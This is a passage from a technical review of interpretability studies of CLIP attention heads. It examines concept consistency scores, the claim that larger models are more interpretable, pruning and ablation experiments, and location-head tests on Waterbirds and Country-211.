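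| One head that carries colour and location | Sees only the labelled property | Finds both | Finds several directions but doesn't name them | Can't tell |
| A narrow head for a property outside the word lists | Depends on the label ChatGPT picks | Misses it | Finds that it is narrow | Finds it only if it follows objects or background |
| Two unrelated heads labelled "Diverse" | Counts them as overlapping | Explains little of either | Separates them | Can't tell |

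The entanglement score also loses information by reducing a model to one number. Under the first formula, a 64-head model scores 0.281 whether 18 heads share one label or nine different labels are each shared by two heads. Listing how many heads have each label would distinguish these cases and let readers apply whichever formula they prefer.

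## Do the scores show that larger models are more interpretable?

Madasu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger CLIP models are generally more interpretable than smaller ones, and in 2025 they drew a similar conclusion from the Concept Consistency Score (CCS). The scores only partly support this. Heads in the two large models share labels less often, and far more of them passed when people matched descriptions to labels by hand. But by CCS, the proportion of heads with at least three matching descriptions is almost the same in large and small models, and OpenAI's large model does worse than its two smaller ones.

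### The six models side by side

Lower is better for entanglement, and higher is better for the other three measures. The last column gives the number of heads that scored 3, 4 or 5, calculated from the published shares. DataComp and LAION-2B are public collections of captioned images.

| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association | CCS@5 | CCS of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.167 | 0.750 (36 of 48) |
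| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 | 0.229 | 0.625 (30 of 48) |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.208 | 0.792 (38 of 48) |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 | 0.271 | 0.771 (37 of 48) |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.250 | 0.656 (42 of 64) |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 | 0.328 | 0.844 (54 of 64) |

The ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B has the best value on all four measures. It beats the smaller ViT-B-16 trained on the same data, which fits the claim that larger models are more interpretable.

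OpenAI's models don't fit this pattern as well. The share of heads with a CCS of 5 (CCS@5) rises from 0.167 and 0.208 in the base models to 0.250 in the large model, but the large model comes last if the cut-off is lowered to 4 or 3. At a cut-off of 3, its share is 0.656, against 0.750 and 0.792 for the base models. Its average CCS is also the lowest, at 3.1 against 3.3 and 3.4. This is because a larger share of its heads are at both ends of the scale, with 17% scoring 0 or 1, compared with 8% in each base model. The large model is therefore better for finding a few clean heads to study, but either base model is better for getting a usable description of most heads.

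Even the rise in CCS@5 is only partly due to model size. The increase from 0.167 to 0.208 is between two base models that differ in patch size, so a larger network can't have caused it.

In two places, the papers' text doesn't match their tables. In the 2024 paper, Madasu and colleagues describe OpenAI's larger model as more entangled than its smaller versions, but in the table it scores 0.359 and the smaller versions score 0.437 and 0.500, so it is less entangled. They may have meant to compare it with the large OpenCLIP model, which scores 0.343, a difference of one head (23 of 64 against 22 of 64).

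The 2025 paper cites the CCS@0 of 0.021 for OpenAI's ViT-B-32 as a sign that smaller models have more heads with low scores. This figure means that one head out of 48 has a score of 0. The large OpenCLIP model also has one such head, and OpenAI's large model has four.

### Hand matching and machine matching

About twice as many heads pass when scored by CCS as when judged by hand, although both methods require three matches. The gap is especially large for the ViT-B-32 trained on DataComp, where 30 heads pass by CCS and 7 by hand.

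If the language-model judges were simply more lenient than the human readers, we might expect all the models to gain by about the same amount. Instead, the base models gain much more:

| Models | Passed by hand (2024) | Pass by CCS (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Four base models | 53 of 192 (28%) | 141 of 192 (73%) |
| Two large models | 65 of 128 (51%) | 96 of 128 (75%) |

The large models lead by 23 percentage points with matching by hand, but by less than 2 with CCS. The strongest evidence that larger models are more interpretable therefore depends on which matching procedure one trusts.

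The procedures also give conflicting results on training data. By hand matching, OpenAI's base models have two to three times as many passing heads as the OpenCLIP base models with the same patch size. By CCS@5, the OpenCLIP models lead by three heads in both comparisons. Madasu and colleagues infer from the 2025 figures that the composition of the training data significantly affects how many interpretable heads a model develops, but for base models, hand matching would reverse the direction of that effect.

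There are several possible causes:

- **Judges.** A person might refuse to count "Objects" or "Descriptive" as a match for anything, while a language model accepts it. This would hurt the base models most, because half of their heads with a CCS of 5 have such broad labels. But it can't explain the whole gap. Of the 37 heads that pass by CCS in the ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, seven are known to have broad labels, and the published lists leave out the labels of another 12, which scored 4. Even if we discard all 19, 18 heads remain, against 8 that passed by hand.
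- **Labels.** If ChatGPT labelled the heads afresh in 2025, a label that fits one description could have been replaced by one that fits three.
- **Number of descriptions.** The 2024 paper requires three matches but doesn't state how many descriptions each head had. If there were more than five, passing would have been easier, and the low scores would be even harder to explain. With only three or four, passing would have been harder.

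These causes could also have acted together. One could separate them by giving the 2024 labels and descriptions to the 2025 judges, and the 2025 ones to human readers who don't know which model each head comes from.

### How much of the difference could be noise

OpenAI's smallest and largest models have CCS@5 values of 0.167 (8 of 48 heads) and 0.250 (16 of 64). In the smaller model, another 15 heads have a score of 4. If the judges had accepted one more description for four of those heads, the two models would be tied at 0.250. Four is a small number here, because the human check of the judges suggests that they and a person would disagree about at least one description in roughly a third of heads.

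We can get a rough idea of the uncertainty by treating each head as an independent draw. This isn't quite right, because the researchers scored every head in the last four layers and didn't take a sample. What we want to know is whether a new round of labelling, or a new model trained the same way, would give similar counts. The usual formula for the difference between two shares gives these ranges:

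| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference in points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS@5, OpenAI ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-14 | 8 of 48 | 16 of 64 | +8 | −7 to +23 |
| CCS of 3 or more, same models | 36 of 48 | 42 of 64 | −9 | −26 to +8 |
| Association, same models | 21 of 48 | 29 of 64 | +2 | −17 to +20 |
| CCS of 3 or more, LAION-2B ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14 | 37 of 48 | 54 of 64 | +7 | −8 to +22 |
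| Association, same models | 8 of 48 | 36 of 64 | +40 | +23 to +56 |

Only the last difference is clearly larger than this kind of noise. The others, including the reversal among OpenAI's models, are compatible with no effect of size, so we can't conclude from the reversal that larger models are less interpretable.

The claim is also about models, and there are only six of them. The two large models rank in the top two on both entanglement and association. On a single measure, this would happen by chance one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to choose two models out of six. The second measure adds less evidence than it appears to, because both depend on labels ChatGPT wrote. A single head could also change the order on association. If one more head in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 had passed, that model would have scored 0.458, above OpenAI's ViT-L-14.

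### What differs besides size

Six models can't separate the effect of size from everything else that varies among them.

OpenAI's three models were trained on the same private dataset, and two of the OpenCLIP models were trained on LAION-2B. The DataComp model has no larger counterpart trained on the same data. It also seems to be a much weaker model, with 42% accuracy on Food-101, a test of recognising dishes, against 84% for OpenAI's ViT-B-32. Counting it as an ordinary base model therefore confuses the effect of size with that of training quality. Yet its CCS@5 is higher than that of OpenAI's ViT-B-32, so a better model doesn't necessarily have a larger share of perfect scores.

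Both large models have 14-pixel patches, and no base model does. Among OpenAI's models, association drops from 0.437 in the base model with 32-pixel patches (ViT-B-32) to 0.354 in the one with 16-pixel patches. This drop is bigger than the difference between ViT-B-32 and the large model.

The large models have 64 scored heads and the base models have 48. More heads give more chances for a label to repeat, which should raise the large models' entanglement. Suppose entanglement is one minus the number of distinct labels divided by the number of heads. If every head drew one of 30 equally likely labels at random, a model with 48 heads would score about 0.50 and a model with 64 heads about 0.58. The base models do average 0.50, but the large ones average 0.35. If this formula is right, the large models' lower entanglement is more impressive than it looks from the averages alone. However, a head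 with a rare label lowers entanglement even if the label doesn't fit. For example, in the 2025 lists, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 has a "Weather" head with a CCS of 0 or 1.

TextSpan uses each model's own text encoder to turn the pool of sentences into vectors. If a larger model's text encoder separates sentences about colour from sentences about lighting more cleanly, its heads will get more consistent lists even if the heads are no more specialised.

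Gandelsman and colleagues may have extended the pool of sentences after looking at the heads of the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, the model with the best value on all four measures. If so, the pool would suit that model better than the others. Scoring the models again with a new pool, written without looking at any model's heads, would show how much of its lead remains.

**Depth.** The last four layers are a third of a base model but only a sixth of a large one. In the base models, nearly half of the heads with a CCS of 5 are in the final layer, so including earlier layers lowers their share. The published head lists let us compare the last sixth of each model, which is two layers in a base model and four in a large one. They also let us leave out the broad labels "Objects", "Subjects", "Visual", "Descriptions" and "Descriptive":

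| Model | CCS of 5, last four layers | Same, without broad labels | CCS of 5, last sixth of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 8 of 48 (17%) | 3 of 48 (6%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 11 of 48 (23%) | 4 of 48 (8%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 of 48 (21%) | 7 of 48 (15%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 13 of 48 (27%) | 7 of 48 (15%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
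| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 of 64 (25%) | 12 of 64 (19%) | 16 of 64 (25%) |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 21 of 64 (33%) | 15 of 64 (23%) | 21 of 64 (33%) |

Leaving out broad labels makes the claim look stronger. The large models then take the top two places, with 21% of their heads remaining, compared with 11% in the base models. But nine of the 12 heads remaining in OpenAI's large model are labelled "Locations", a property for which the pool has a great many sentences. Without the "Locations" heads, OpenAI's three models have one, six and three heads left, in the table's order.

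The claim looks weaker when we match the models by relative depth. The share of heads with a CCS of 5 is then 28% in the base models and 29% in the large ones, and it is 33% in both LAION-2B models. If we make both changes, the shares are 20% in the base models and 21% in the large ones.

Neither choice of layers is clearly right. The ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues support using the last four layers in models of either size. But comparing the last sixth of a larger network with the last third of a smaller one is an odd way to test whether the larger one organises its heads better. The result for CCS@5 depends on this choice, so a larger share of perfect heads isn't good evidence that size itself helps.

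A cleaner test would be to train models of different sizes on the same data with the same patch size, use one fixed list of labels, and report the scores layer by layer. Training several models of each size that differ only in their random starting weights would also show how much those weights affect the scores.

### Newer encoders and models without a class token

Gentile and colleagues extend the comparison to more models, using a method that works from a head's weights instead of these scores. They find a colour head in ViT-L-14 and a similar one in the larger ViT-H-14. They also find location heads in ViT-L-14 and in a ViT-L-14 from MobileCLIP, a family of CLIP-like models that Apple designed to run fast. They conclude that specialised heads emerge whatever the model's scale or training method. These examples are evidence that the roles recur, but they don't show whether larger models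 have a greater share of specialised heads.

Nobody seems to have published an association score, an entanglement score or a CCS for SigLIP 2, an image-text model that Google released in 2025. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) compares it with CLIP, but studies interactions between image patches and words, not heads. Models with the same name can also differ in ways that matter. Both models in that comparison are called ViT-B-32, but the CLIP model divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 patches, while the SigLIP 2 model divides a 256 by 256 pixel image into 64.

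One can't apply the CLIP decomposition to SigLIP 2 unchanged. As *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains, SigLIP 2 has no class token. Instead, a learned vector called a probe attends to all the patches after the last layer, and the result passes through an MLP. If y_i is the final vector of patch i after layer normalisation, the image vector e is

$$u = \sum_{m}\sum_{i} W_{VO}^{m}\,\alpha_i^{m}\,y_i, \qquad e = u + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(u))$$

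Here m runs over the heads of this pooling layer, α is the attention weight from the probe to patch i, and LN is layer normalisation. Constant terms are left out.

The first equation is still a sum. Each y_i comes from everything that earlier layers added to patch i, so we can trace what an earlier head wrote into every patch and add up how much of it reaches u:

$$u_{l,h} = \sum_{m}\sum_{i} W_{VO}^{m}\,\alpha_i^{m}\,S_i\,x_i^{l,h}$$

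In this formula, x is what head h in layer l writes into patch i. S_i is the layer normalisation of that patch, with the standard deviation fixed at its value for the image, much as in CLIP. The probe's attention weights are also fixed, so the formula ignores any effect the head has on them. Fixing these weights is unnecessary for a late head's direct contribution in CLIP, because the head writes directly into the class token.

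The MLP is the main obstacle because its output for a sum isn't the sum of its outputs for the parts. For example, suppose one unit in the MLP turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If one head contributes 3 and another contributes −2, the unit outputs 1. Separately, the two heads would produce 3 and 0. There is no unique way to divide the 1 between them.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* adapts three CLIP methods to this design, but they make heatmaps of patches and don't describe heads. In one of them, a single patch gets an attention weight of 1 and passes through the whole path, including the MLP. This gives each patch a vector to compare with text. Because of the MLP, these vectors don't add up to the image vector, so the same approach wouldn't give an exact split over heads.

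Researchers could replace the direct contribution of the MLP after SigLIP 2's pooling layer with its average and measure zero-shot accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues did this with CLIP's MLPs and lost little accuracy. If accuracy stayed high for SigLIP 2, researchers could check again which layers matter and then run TextSpan on the terms u_{l,h}. If it fell sharply, the descriptions would cover only the part of the image vector that bypasses the MLP, and a CCS for SigLIP 2 wouldn't be comparable with one for CLIP.

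## Do heads with consistent descriptions matter more for accuracy?

In 2025, Madasu and colleagues tested whether the Concept Consistency Score (CCS) predicts which heads matter most for CLIP's accuracy. They switched off a model's most consistent heads, then its least consistent ones, and compared the resulting accuracy. Removing the most consistent heads usually lowered accuracy more. However, every model had more of these heads than of the least consistent ones, and in both ViT-B-16 models they were also much closer to the output.

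### The pruning experiment

Soft pruning sets all of a head's attention weights to zero, so the head writes nothing and the rest of the network runs on without it. In one run, Madasu and colleagues switched off every head with a CCS of 5 (the high group), and in another every head with a CCS of 0 or 1 (the low group). They measured zero-shot accuracy on seven image collections:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small photos in 10 and 100 categories
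- Food-101, dishes
- Country-211, where the model has to name the country in which someone took a photo
- Oxford-Pets, breeds of cats and dogs
- ImageNet-A, photos that earlier classifiers got wrong
- ImageNet-R, drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories

OpenAI's ViT-B-16 shows the clearest effect. Without its ten high heads, accuracy falls from 68.22% to 51.70% on CIFAR-100 and from 49.85% to 25.49% on ImageNet-A. Without its four low heads, it is still 65.38% and 47.27%. Averaging the published losses over all seven collections gives this picture:

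| Model | High heads removed | Average loss in points | Low heads removed | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 8 | 8.4 | 4 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 11 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 | 15.0 | 4 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 13 | 13.1 | 6 | 8.0 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 | 2.5 | 11 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 21 | 4.9 | 3 | −0.1 (a gain) |

Across six models and seven datasets, removing the high-consistency heads leaves accuracy lower than removing the low-consistency heads in 37 of 42 comparisons. One comparison is a tie, and the result is reversed in the other four. Three of those four differences are smaller than one percentage point. The fourth is for the LAION-2B ViT-B-16 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy drops from 82.82% to 78.91% without the high-consistency heads and to 75.38% without the low-consistency heads.

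The claim that pruning low-consistency heads "has a minimal effect" does not hold for the same model on Oxford-Pets. Removing six of them lowers accuracy from 65.79% to 49.81%, almost as much as removing 13 high-consistency heads, which lowers it to 48.48%.

In both ViT-L-14 models, accuracy on Oxford-Pets rises when either group of heads is removed. The LAION-2B model goes from 54.10% to 56.12% without its high heads and to 57.16% without its low heads. Its original accuracy is strangely low, though, almost 12 points behind the LAION-2B ViT-B-16, which it beats on the other six collections. Something about the test, such as the wording of the class sentences, may suit the large model badly, in which case almost any change to the model could help.

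Madasu and colleagues also tested video retrieval, in which a model finds the clip that matches a sentence. They report that pruning the high-consistency heads substantially lowered performance on three video collections (MSRVTT, MSVD and DiDeMo), while pruning low-consistency or random heads left it much closer to the intact model's. This extends the finding beyond naming categories, but the same problems of interpretation apply because the groups of heads are the same.

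### Unequal groups

The high-CCS group contains more heads than the low-CCS group in all six models. In the LAION-2B ViT-L-14, the high group has 21 heads and the low group has three. Removing 21 heads would probably reduce accuracy more than removing three, even if CCS were unrelated to a head's importance.

A crude correction is to divide each accuracy loss by the number of heads removed. Leaving aside the two Oxford-Pets results where accuracy rose, the loss per head is larger for high-consistency heads in 29 of 40 comparisons, larger for low-consistency heads in 10, and tied in one. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, removing high-consistency heads lowers accuracy by 1.7 to 4.7 times as much per head, on average, as removing low-consistency ones, depending on the collection. In the LAION-2B ViT-B-16, the loss per head is larger for low-consistency heads on four of the seven collections.

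Dividing the accuracy loss by the number of heads removed isn't a fair correction if some heads carry the same information. Removing one of two such heads may barely lower accuracy, while removing both may lower it a lot. A large group is more likely to contain both, so its loss per head can be higher even if no single head in it matters more.

Madasu and colleagues therefore added a control in which they pruned as many heads as there were in the high group, drawn at random from the heads without a CCS of 5, and averaged the results over five draws. They report that random pruning caused only minor losses and that pruning the high heads caused consistently larger ones. The number of heads removed is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

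For the version published in November 2025, Madasu and colleagues also removed equal numbers of high and low heads and tested the models on CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Country-211. They again report that accuracy fell substantially more when they removed the high heads. They don't explain on their project page how they chose the heads, which matters because the groups differ so much in size. The LAION-2B ViT-L-14 has only three low heads, and there are 1,330 ways to pick three of its 21 high heads. A single pick could easily be unrepresentative, and repeating the test with many different picks would show how much the result varies.

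### Closeness to the output

Neither control, as described, matches the groups by layer. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, the final layer contains a quarter of all scored heads, compared with 6 of the 10 high-consistency heads and 1 of the 4 low-consistency heads.

The random control may have made this imbalance worse. Because it excludes the high heads, it draws from what is left, and in that model only half of the final layer is left. The published description doesn't state which layers the random heads came from. If they came from the last four, one can calculate how many would be in the final layer on average:

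| Model | Final-layer heads in the high group | Expected in a random group | Share of the final layer that the high group removes | Average loss from removing the high group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 6 | 1.6 | 50% | 15.0 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 6 | 2.2 | 50% | 13.1 |
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 4 | 1.6 | 33% | 8.4 |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 4 | 2.4 | 33% | 1.5 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 5 | 5.4 | 31% | 4.9 |
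| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 3 | 4.3 | 19% | 2.5 |

The models that lose a larger share of their final layer also lose more accuracy, except for the DataComp model, which is weak to begin with and has little accuracy to lose on several collections. With so few models, the pattern could be a coincidence. The table also offers a possible explanation for Madasu and colleagues' finding that high and random pruning differ less in the larger models. In the base models, the high group has about two to four times as many final-layer heads as a random group would, while in the large models it has slightly fewer.

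They suggest that larger models either are more redundant or spread their information over more heads. To test which, they introduced the Concentrated Concept Ratio, which Thoughtworks defines as the number of labels shared by more than one high head, divided by the number of high heads. Larger models have a lower ratio, so Thoughtworks concludes that their robustness comes from distributed information rather than duplicate heads.

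The ratio can't support this conclusion, because it counts a repeated label only once, no matter how many heads have it. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 has nine high heads labelled "Locations" and two labelled "Objects", so by the published lists its ratio is 2/16, or 0.125. If all 16 heads had the same label, the ratio would fall to 1/16, even though the labels would suggest the most duplication possible. If we instead count the heads that share a label, we get 21 of 37 (57%) in the large models and 27 of 42 (64%) in the base models, which is a very small difference.

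Large models might also lose less accuracy simply because their high groups make up a smaller share of their heads, 4% and 5% compared with 6% to 9% in the base models.

Depth can't be the whole explanation either. None of the six low heads in the LAION-2B ViT-B-16 is in the final layer, yet removing them still lowers accuracy by 8 points on average. In OpenAI's ViT-B-32, half the heads in each group are in the final layer, and the rest are spread similarly over the other three layers. Removing the high heads lowers accuracy by 1.05 points per head, compared with 0.57 for the low heads. This is the best evidence in the published numbers that consistency matters apart from depth, but it rests on only 12 heads and on dividing the total drop by the number of heads, which is unreliable when heads overlap.

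The importance of late heads may also differ between transformers. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that heads in the higher layers of language models are less important, and prunes them first. In CLIP, the ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues singled out the last four layers, which suggests that late heads matter more there.

### What zeroing a head removes

Soft pruning differs in two ways from the mean ablation that Gandelsman and colleagues used, and both affect what a loss in accuracy means.

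The first difference concerns the average itself. A head's effect on the match between image k and a class sentence with text vector t has a constant part and a part that varies from image to image:

$$\langle t, c_k\rangle = \langle t, c_{\text{avg}}\rangle + \langle t, c_k - c_{\text{avg}}\rangle$$

Mean ablation removes only the part of a head's output that varies with the image. Zeroing also removes the constant part, which can matter a lot even though it contains no information about the image.

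Suppose that, for every image, a head adds 2 to the score for "dog" and nothing to the score for "cat". The rest of the network gives a photo of a dog 10 for "dog" and 11 for "cat", and a photo of a cat 8 for "dog" and 11 for "cat". The head raises the "dog" scores to 12 and 10, so the model labels both photos correctly. Without the head, the model labels both photos "cat", and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Mean ablation would change nothing, because the head adds the same amounts to the scores for every image.

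Zeroing a head can also raise accuracy if the head's constant part pushes every image towards the wrong class. This could explain some of the gains on Oxford-Pets.

The second difference is that zeroing a head changes the input to all later layers, so the measured effect includes the head's indirect effects. Later heads may partly make up for the loss, as Gandelsman and colleagues found with neurons. They may also do worse because they receive tokens unlike those in training. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* reports that removing heads from a language model changes the magnitude of its internal vectors, and that rescaling those vectors significantly improves performance. At least in language models, then, part of the damage from pruning comes from the change in magnitude rather than from lost information.

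| | Soft pruning | Mean ablation of the direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant part of the head's output | Removed | Kept |
| Input to later layers | Changed | Unchanged |
| Question it answers | What happens if someone disables this head? | Does the variation this head adds to the output help? |

Soft pruning is the right method for someone who wants to run the model without certain heads. Mean ablation is closer to what CCS describes, because TextSpan also subtracts the average and uses only the direct contribution. Both methods can make late heads look more important than early ones. When soft pruning removes a final-layer head, no later attention layer can compensate, while mean ablation of direct contributions ignores an earlier head's effects through later layers. Heads therefore need to be compared within the same layer whichever method is used.

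### Heads whose removal helps

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that make CLIP worse. They ablated all 144 heads of a ViT-B Chinese-CLIP model, one at a time. Chinese-CLIP has the same design as CLIP but was trained on about 200 million pairs of images and Chinese texts. They tested how well the model found the right image for a sentence among 1,000 image-text pairs from the COCO-CN collection. Their measure, mean recall, averages how often the right image ranks first, in the top five and in the top ten.

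Removing head 6 in layer 11 raised the intact model's score by 1.2 points, from 79.9 to 81.1. The next-largest gains, from removing four other heads, were 0.8 or 0.9 points. All five heads are in the last three layers, so late heads can be harmful as well as helpful.

When Lin and colleagues removed every head whose individual removal had helped, mean recall rose by 2.6 points to 82.5. On a separate test set, it rose by 1.5 points, from 81.1 to 82.6. Gains normally shrink on new data when researchers pick the best of many options on the old data. The largest gain from removing a single head, 1.2 points, is probably too high for the same reason, but the test set result shows that removing the whole group does improve recall.

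To ablate a head, they multiply its attention to the image patches by 0.1, then rescale all its weights to sum to 1, which shifts attention to the class token. This differs from both zeroing and mean ablation. A head that gave the class token 20% of its attention now gives it 71%, but a head that gave it only 2% now gives it 17% and still gives the patches 83%. The method thus leaves some heads much more intact than others, so a small effect may only mean that a head was barely ablated.

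Lin and colleagues then searched for the best set of heads to remove from OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B. They used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates promising sets over many rounds, and 1,000 image-text pairs from the photo collection MS COCO. Removing the selected heads raised mean recall on the MS COCO test images from 58.9 to 61.5 for ViT-B, from 63.7 to 66.1 for ViT-L and from 66.8 to 68.7 for ViT-H.

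On another collection, ReCoS, removing heads from the ViT-B raised the share of correct first results from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images. For non-natural images, it lowered the share from 17.1% to 14.6%, so whether a head is harmful depends on the task.

Because removing some heads raises accuracy, small losses in the CCS experiment's random control don't show that the randomly pruned heads have little influence. If a random group contains one head whose removal lowers accuracy by 1.5 points and another whose removal raises it by 1.2, the total loss may be only about 0.3 points, although both heads have a large influence. Nobody seems to have published CCS values for the heads that Lin and colleagues found harmful, so we don't know whether those heads have consistent descriptions.

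### Separating consistency from influence

The final layers of OpenAI's ViT-B-16 and the LAION-2B ViT-B-16 each have six heads with a CCS of 5 and six with lower scores. A simple first test would be to remove each half in turn and compare the drop in accuracy. The halves have the same number of heads and come from the same layer, so only consistency would differ systematically. If removing the high-scoring half lowered accuracy much more in both models, depth could not explain the difference.

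A fuller test would use all 320 scored heads. The published comparison of high and low heads covers only 115 of them. With the loss Δ from mean-ablating each head separately, one could fit

$$\Delta_h = \beta\,\text{CCS}(h) + \gamma_{\text{layer}(h)} + \delta\,\text{Var}(h) + \varepsilon_h$$

Here γ is a separate constant for each layer of each model, Var(h) is the total variance of the head's output across images, and ε is the residual. The equation includes the variance because a head whose output varies a lot can affect accuracy a lot, whatever its descriptions. A clearly positive β would mean that more consistent heads matter more for accuracy than less consistent heads in the same layer with the same variance.

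Removing heads one at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) avoids this problem in language models by giving every head an adjustable gate and fitting all the gates together with gradient-based optimisation, which takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The resulting scores agreed well with the effects of targeted ablations. Lin and colleagues already fit a gate for each head in a second version of their method for CLIP, so researchers could compare such gates with CCS, layer by layer.

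They would need to do this on several kinds of task, because the high groups don't cover all properties equally. In OpenAI's ViT-L-14, where most of the high heads are location heads, removing the high group lowers accuracy by 8.70 points on Country-211 and by at most 2.62 on any other collection.

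## Does removing the heads labelled with a property remove that property?

Removing a head can lower CLIP's general accuracy for reasons unrelated to the head's label, such as its closeness to the output, so a general drop can't confirm the label. If the head's role is location, removing it should make CLIP worse at recognising places but hardly affect how well it recognises dogs or cups. This pattern can confirm the label because it would be unlikely if the label were wrong.

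The cleanest design crosses two groups of heads with two tasks. Let A be the location heads, B the object heads, a location task be a, and an object task be b. L(A, a) is the share of accuracy that the model loses on task a without the heads in A. The quantity of interest is

$$S = \big[L(A,a) - L(A,b)\big] - \big[L(B,a) - L(B,b)\big]$$

S is positive only if the damage from removing heads depends on whether they match the task. If group A matters more for both tasks, so that removing it lowers performance by 6% on each while removing B lowers it by 1% on each, S is 0. S is also 0 if task a is easier to disrupt, so that removing either group lowers performance by 6% on a and 1% on b.

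### Birds on the wrong background

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their location labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Models tend to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water because the background is a misleading clue. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background.

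If the location label is right, removing the heads that carry it should improve the model's performance here, because the background should have less influence while the information about the bird survives. This is a demanding test, since damaging a model doesn't usually improve it.

The researchers read the TextSpan descriptions, marked every head that seemed to deal with geography or the type of setting, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of all these heads. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

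| Model | Worst-group accuracy before | Best of five random ablations | Location heads ablated | Gain over original | Gain over best random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 25.2 | 15.2 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 6.1 | 6.3 |

The location heads beat the best random group in all three models, which supports the labels. But in ViT-L-14, the best random group achieved 10 of the 25 points, so against that baseline the labels account for about 15 points at most. This baseline is strict because it uses the best of five trials, and the average random group presumably did worse. Ten heads is a reasonable group size for ViT-L-14, since ChatGPT later labelled at least ten of its heads "Locations".

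With two classes, random guessing would give 50% accuracy in every group. All three models start below 50% on their worst group, so a change that only made their predictions more random could raise that accuracy towards 50%. This could explain much of the gain in ViT-B-16, but it can't explain a worst-group accuracy of 72.9%. ViT-H-14 still does worse than guessing on its worst group without the location heads, so either the background still causes errors or some other problem remains.

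Worst-group accuracy can also rise because the model's overall bias towards one answer changes. For example, a model might correctly classify 48% of waterbirds on land and 90% of landbirds on water. If it became more likely to answer "waterbird" on every image, these figures might become 65% and 75%. Worst-group accuracy would rise by 17 points, although the background would matter as much as before. Mean ablation can cause such a shift if the average comes from other images, such as ImageNet's, because a head's average output on those images may favour one of the two answers. A more direct test would paste the same bird onto both backgrounds and measure how much the difference between the two images' scores shrinks after ablation.

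### Location heads and naming the country

In 2025, Madasu and colleagues predicted the opposite, that removing location heads would harm a task that depends on location. They switched off the heads with a Concept Consistency Score (CCS) of 5 and a label for the chosen property. Without the location heads, ViT-B-16's accuracy on Country-211 fell from 22.81% to 14.09%. Removing heads with unrelated labels, such as animals, had little effect.

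The starting accuracy shows that the model is OpenAI's ViT-B-16. In the published head lists for that model, only head 6 in the final layer has both a CCS of 5 and the label "Locations". Two more heads with that score are labelled "Settings". Removing all ten high-scoring heads lowers accuracy on this task by 12.09 points, so between one and three of them account for 8.72 points, or 72% of the loss.

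This comparison is also fairer than the one between high- and low-scoring heads. The only high-scoring heads labelled "Animals" and "Colors" are also in the final layer. If Madasu and colleagues took the labels literally, they compared single heads from the same layer, so neither the depth nor the number of heads can explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that a label predicts what a head does, although it covers only one model and one property.

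The effects on objects are much smaller. In a ViT-B-32 with an initial accuracy of 87.6%, the results were:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86.02% | 1.58 |
| Locations | 87.02% | 0.58 |
| Colours | 87.22% | 0.38 |

The order of the losses fits the labels, but OpenAI's ViT-B-32 has three high-scoring object heads, two location heads and one colour head. If the test used this model, the losses per head are 0.53, 0.29 and 0.38 points, and the object heads hardly stand out. "Objects" is also one of the broad labels, so only a weak prediction can be drawn from it. In ViT-L-14, removing the object heads lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 91.25%, and removing location or colour heads had a negligible effect.

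Madasu and colleagues attribute the 87.6% and 92.1% figures to CIFAR-10, but neither matches the starting figures in their main CIFAR-10 results, which are 75.68% and 72.07% for the two ViT-B-32 models and 86.94% and 88.29% for the two ViT-L-14 models. Either the object results come from a different test setting or collection, or one set of numbers is wrong. The Country-211 result has no such discrepancy.

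On Country-211, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 loses 27% of its accuracy when all its high-scoring heads, most of which are location heads, are removed. ViT-B-16 loses 38% when only its location heads are removed. This fits the idea that the larger model spreads location information over more heads.

### Do consistent heads cause social bias?

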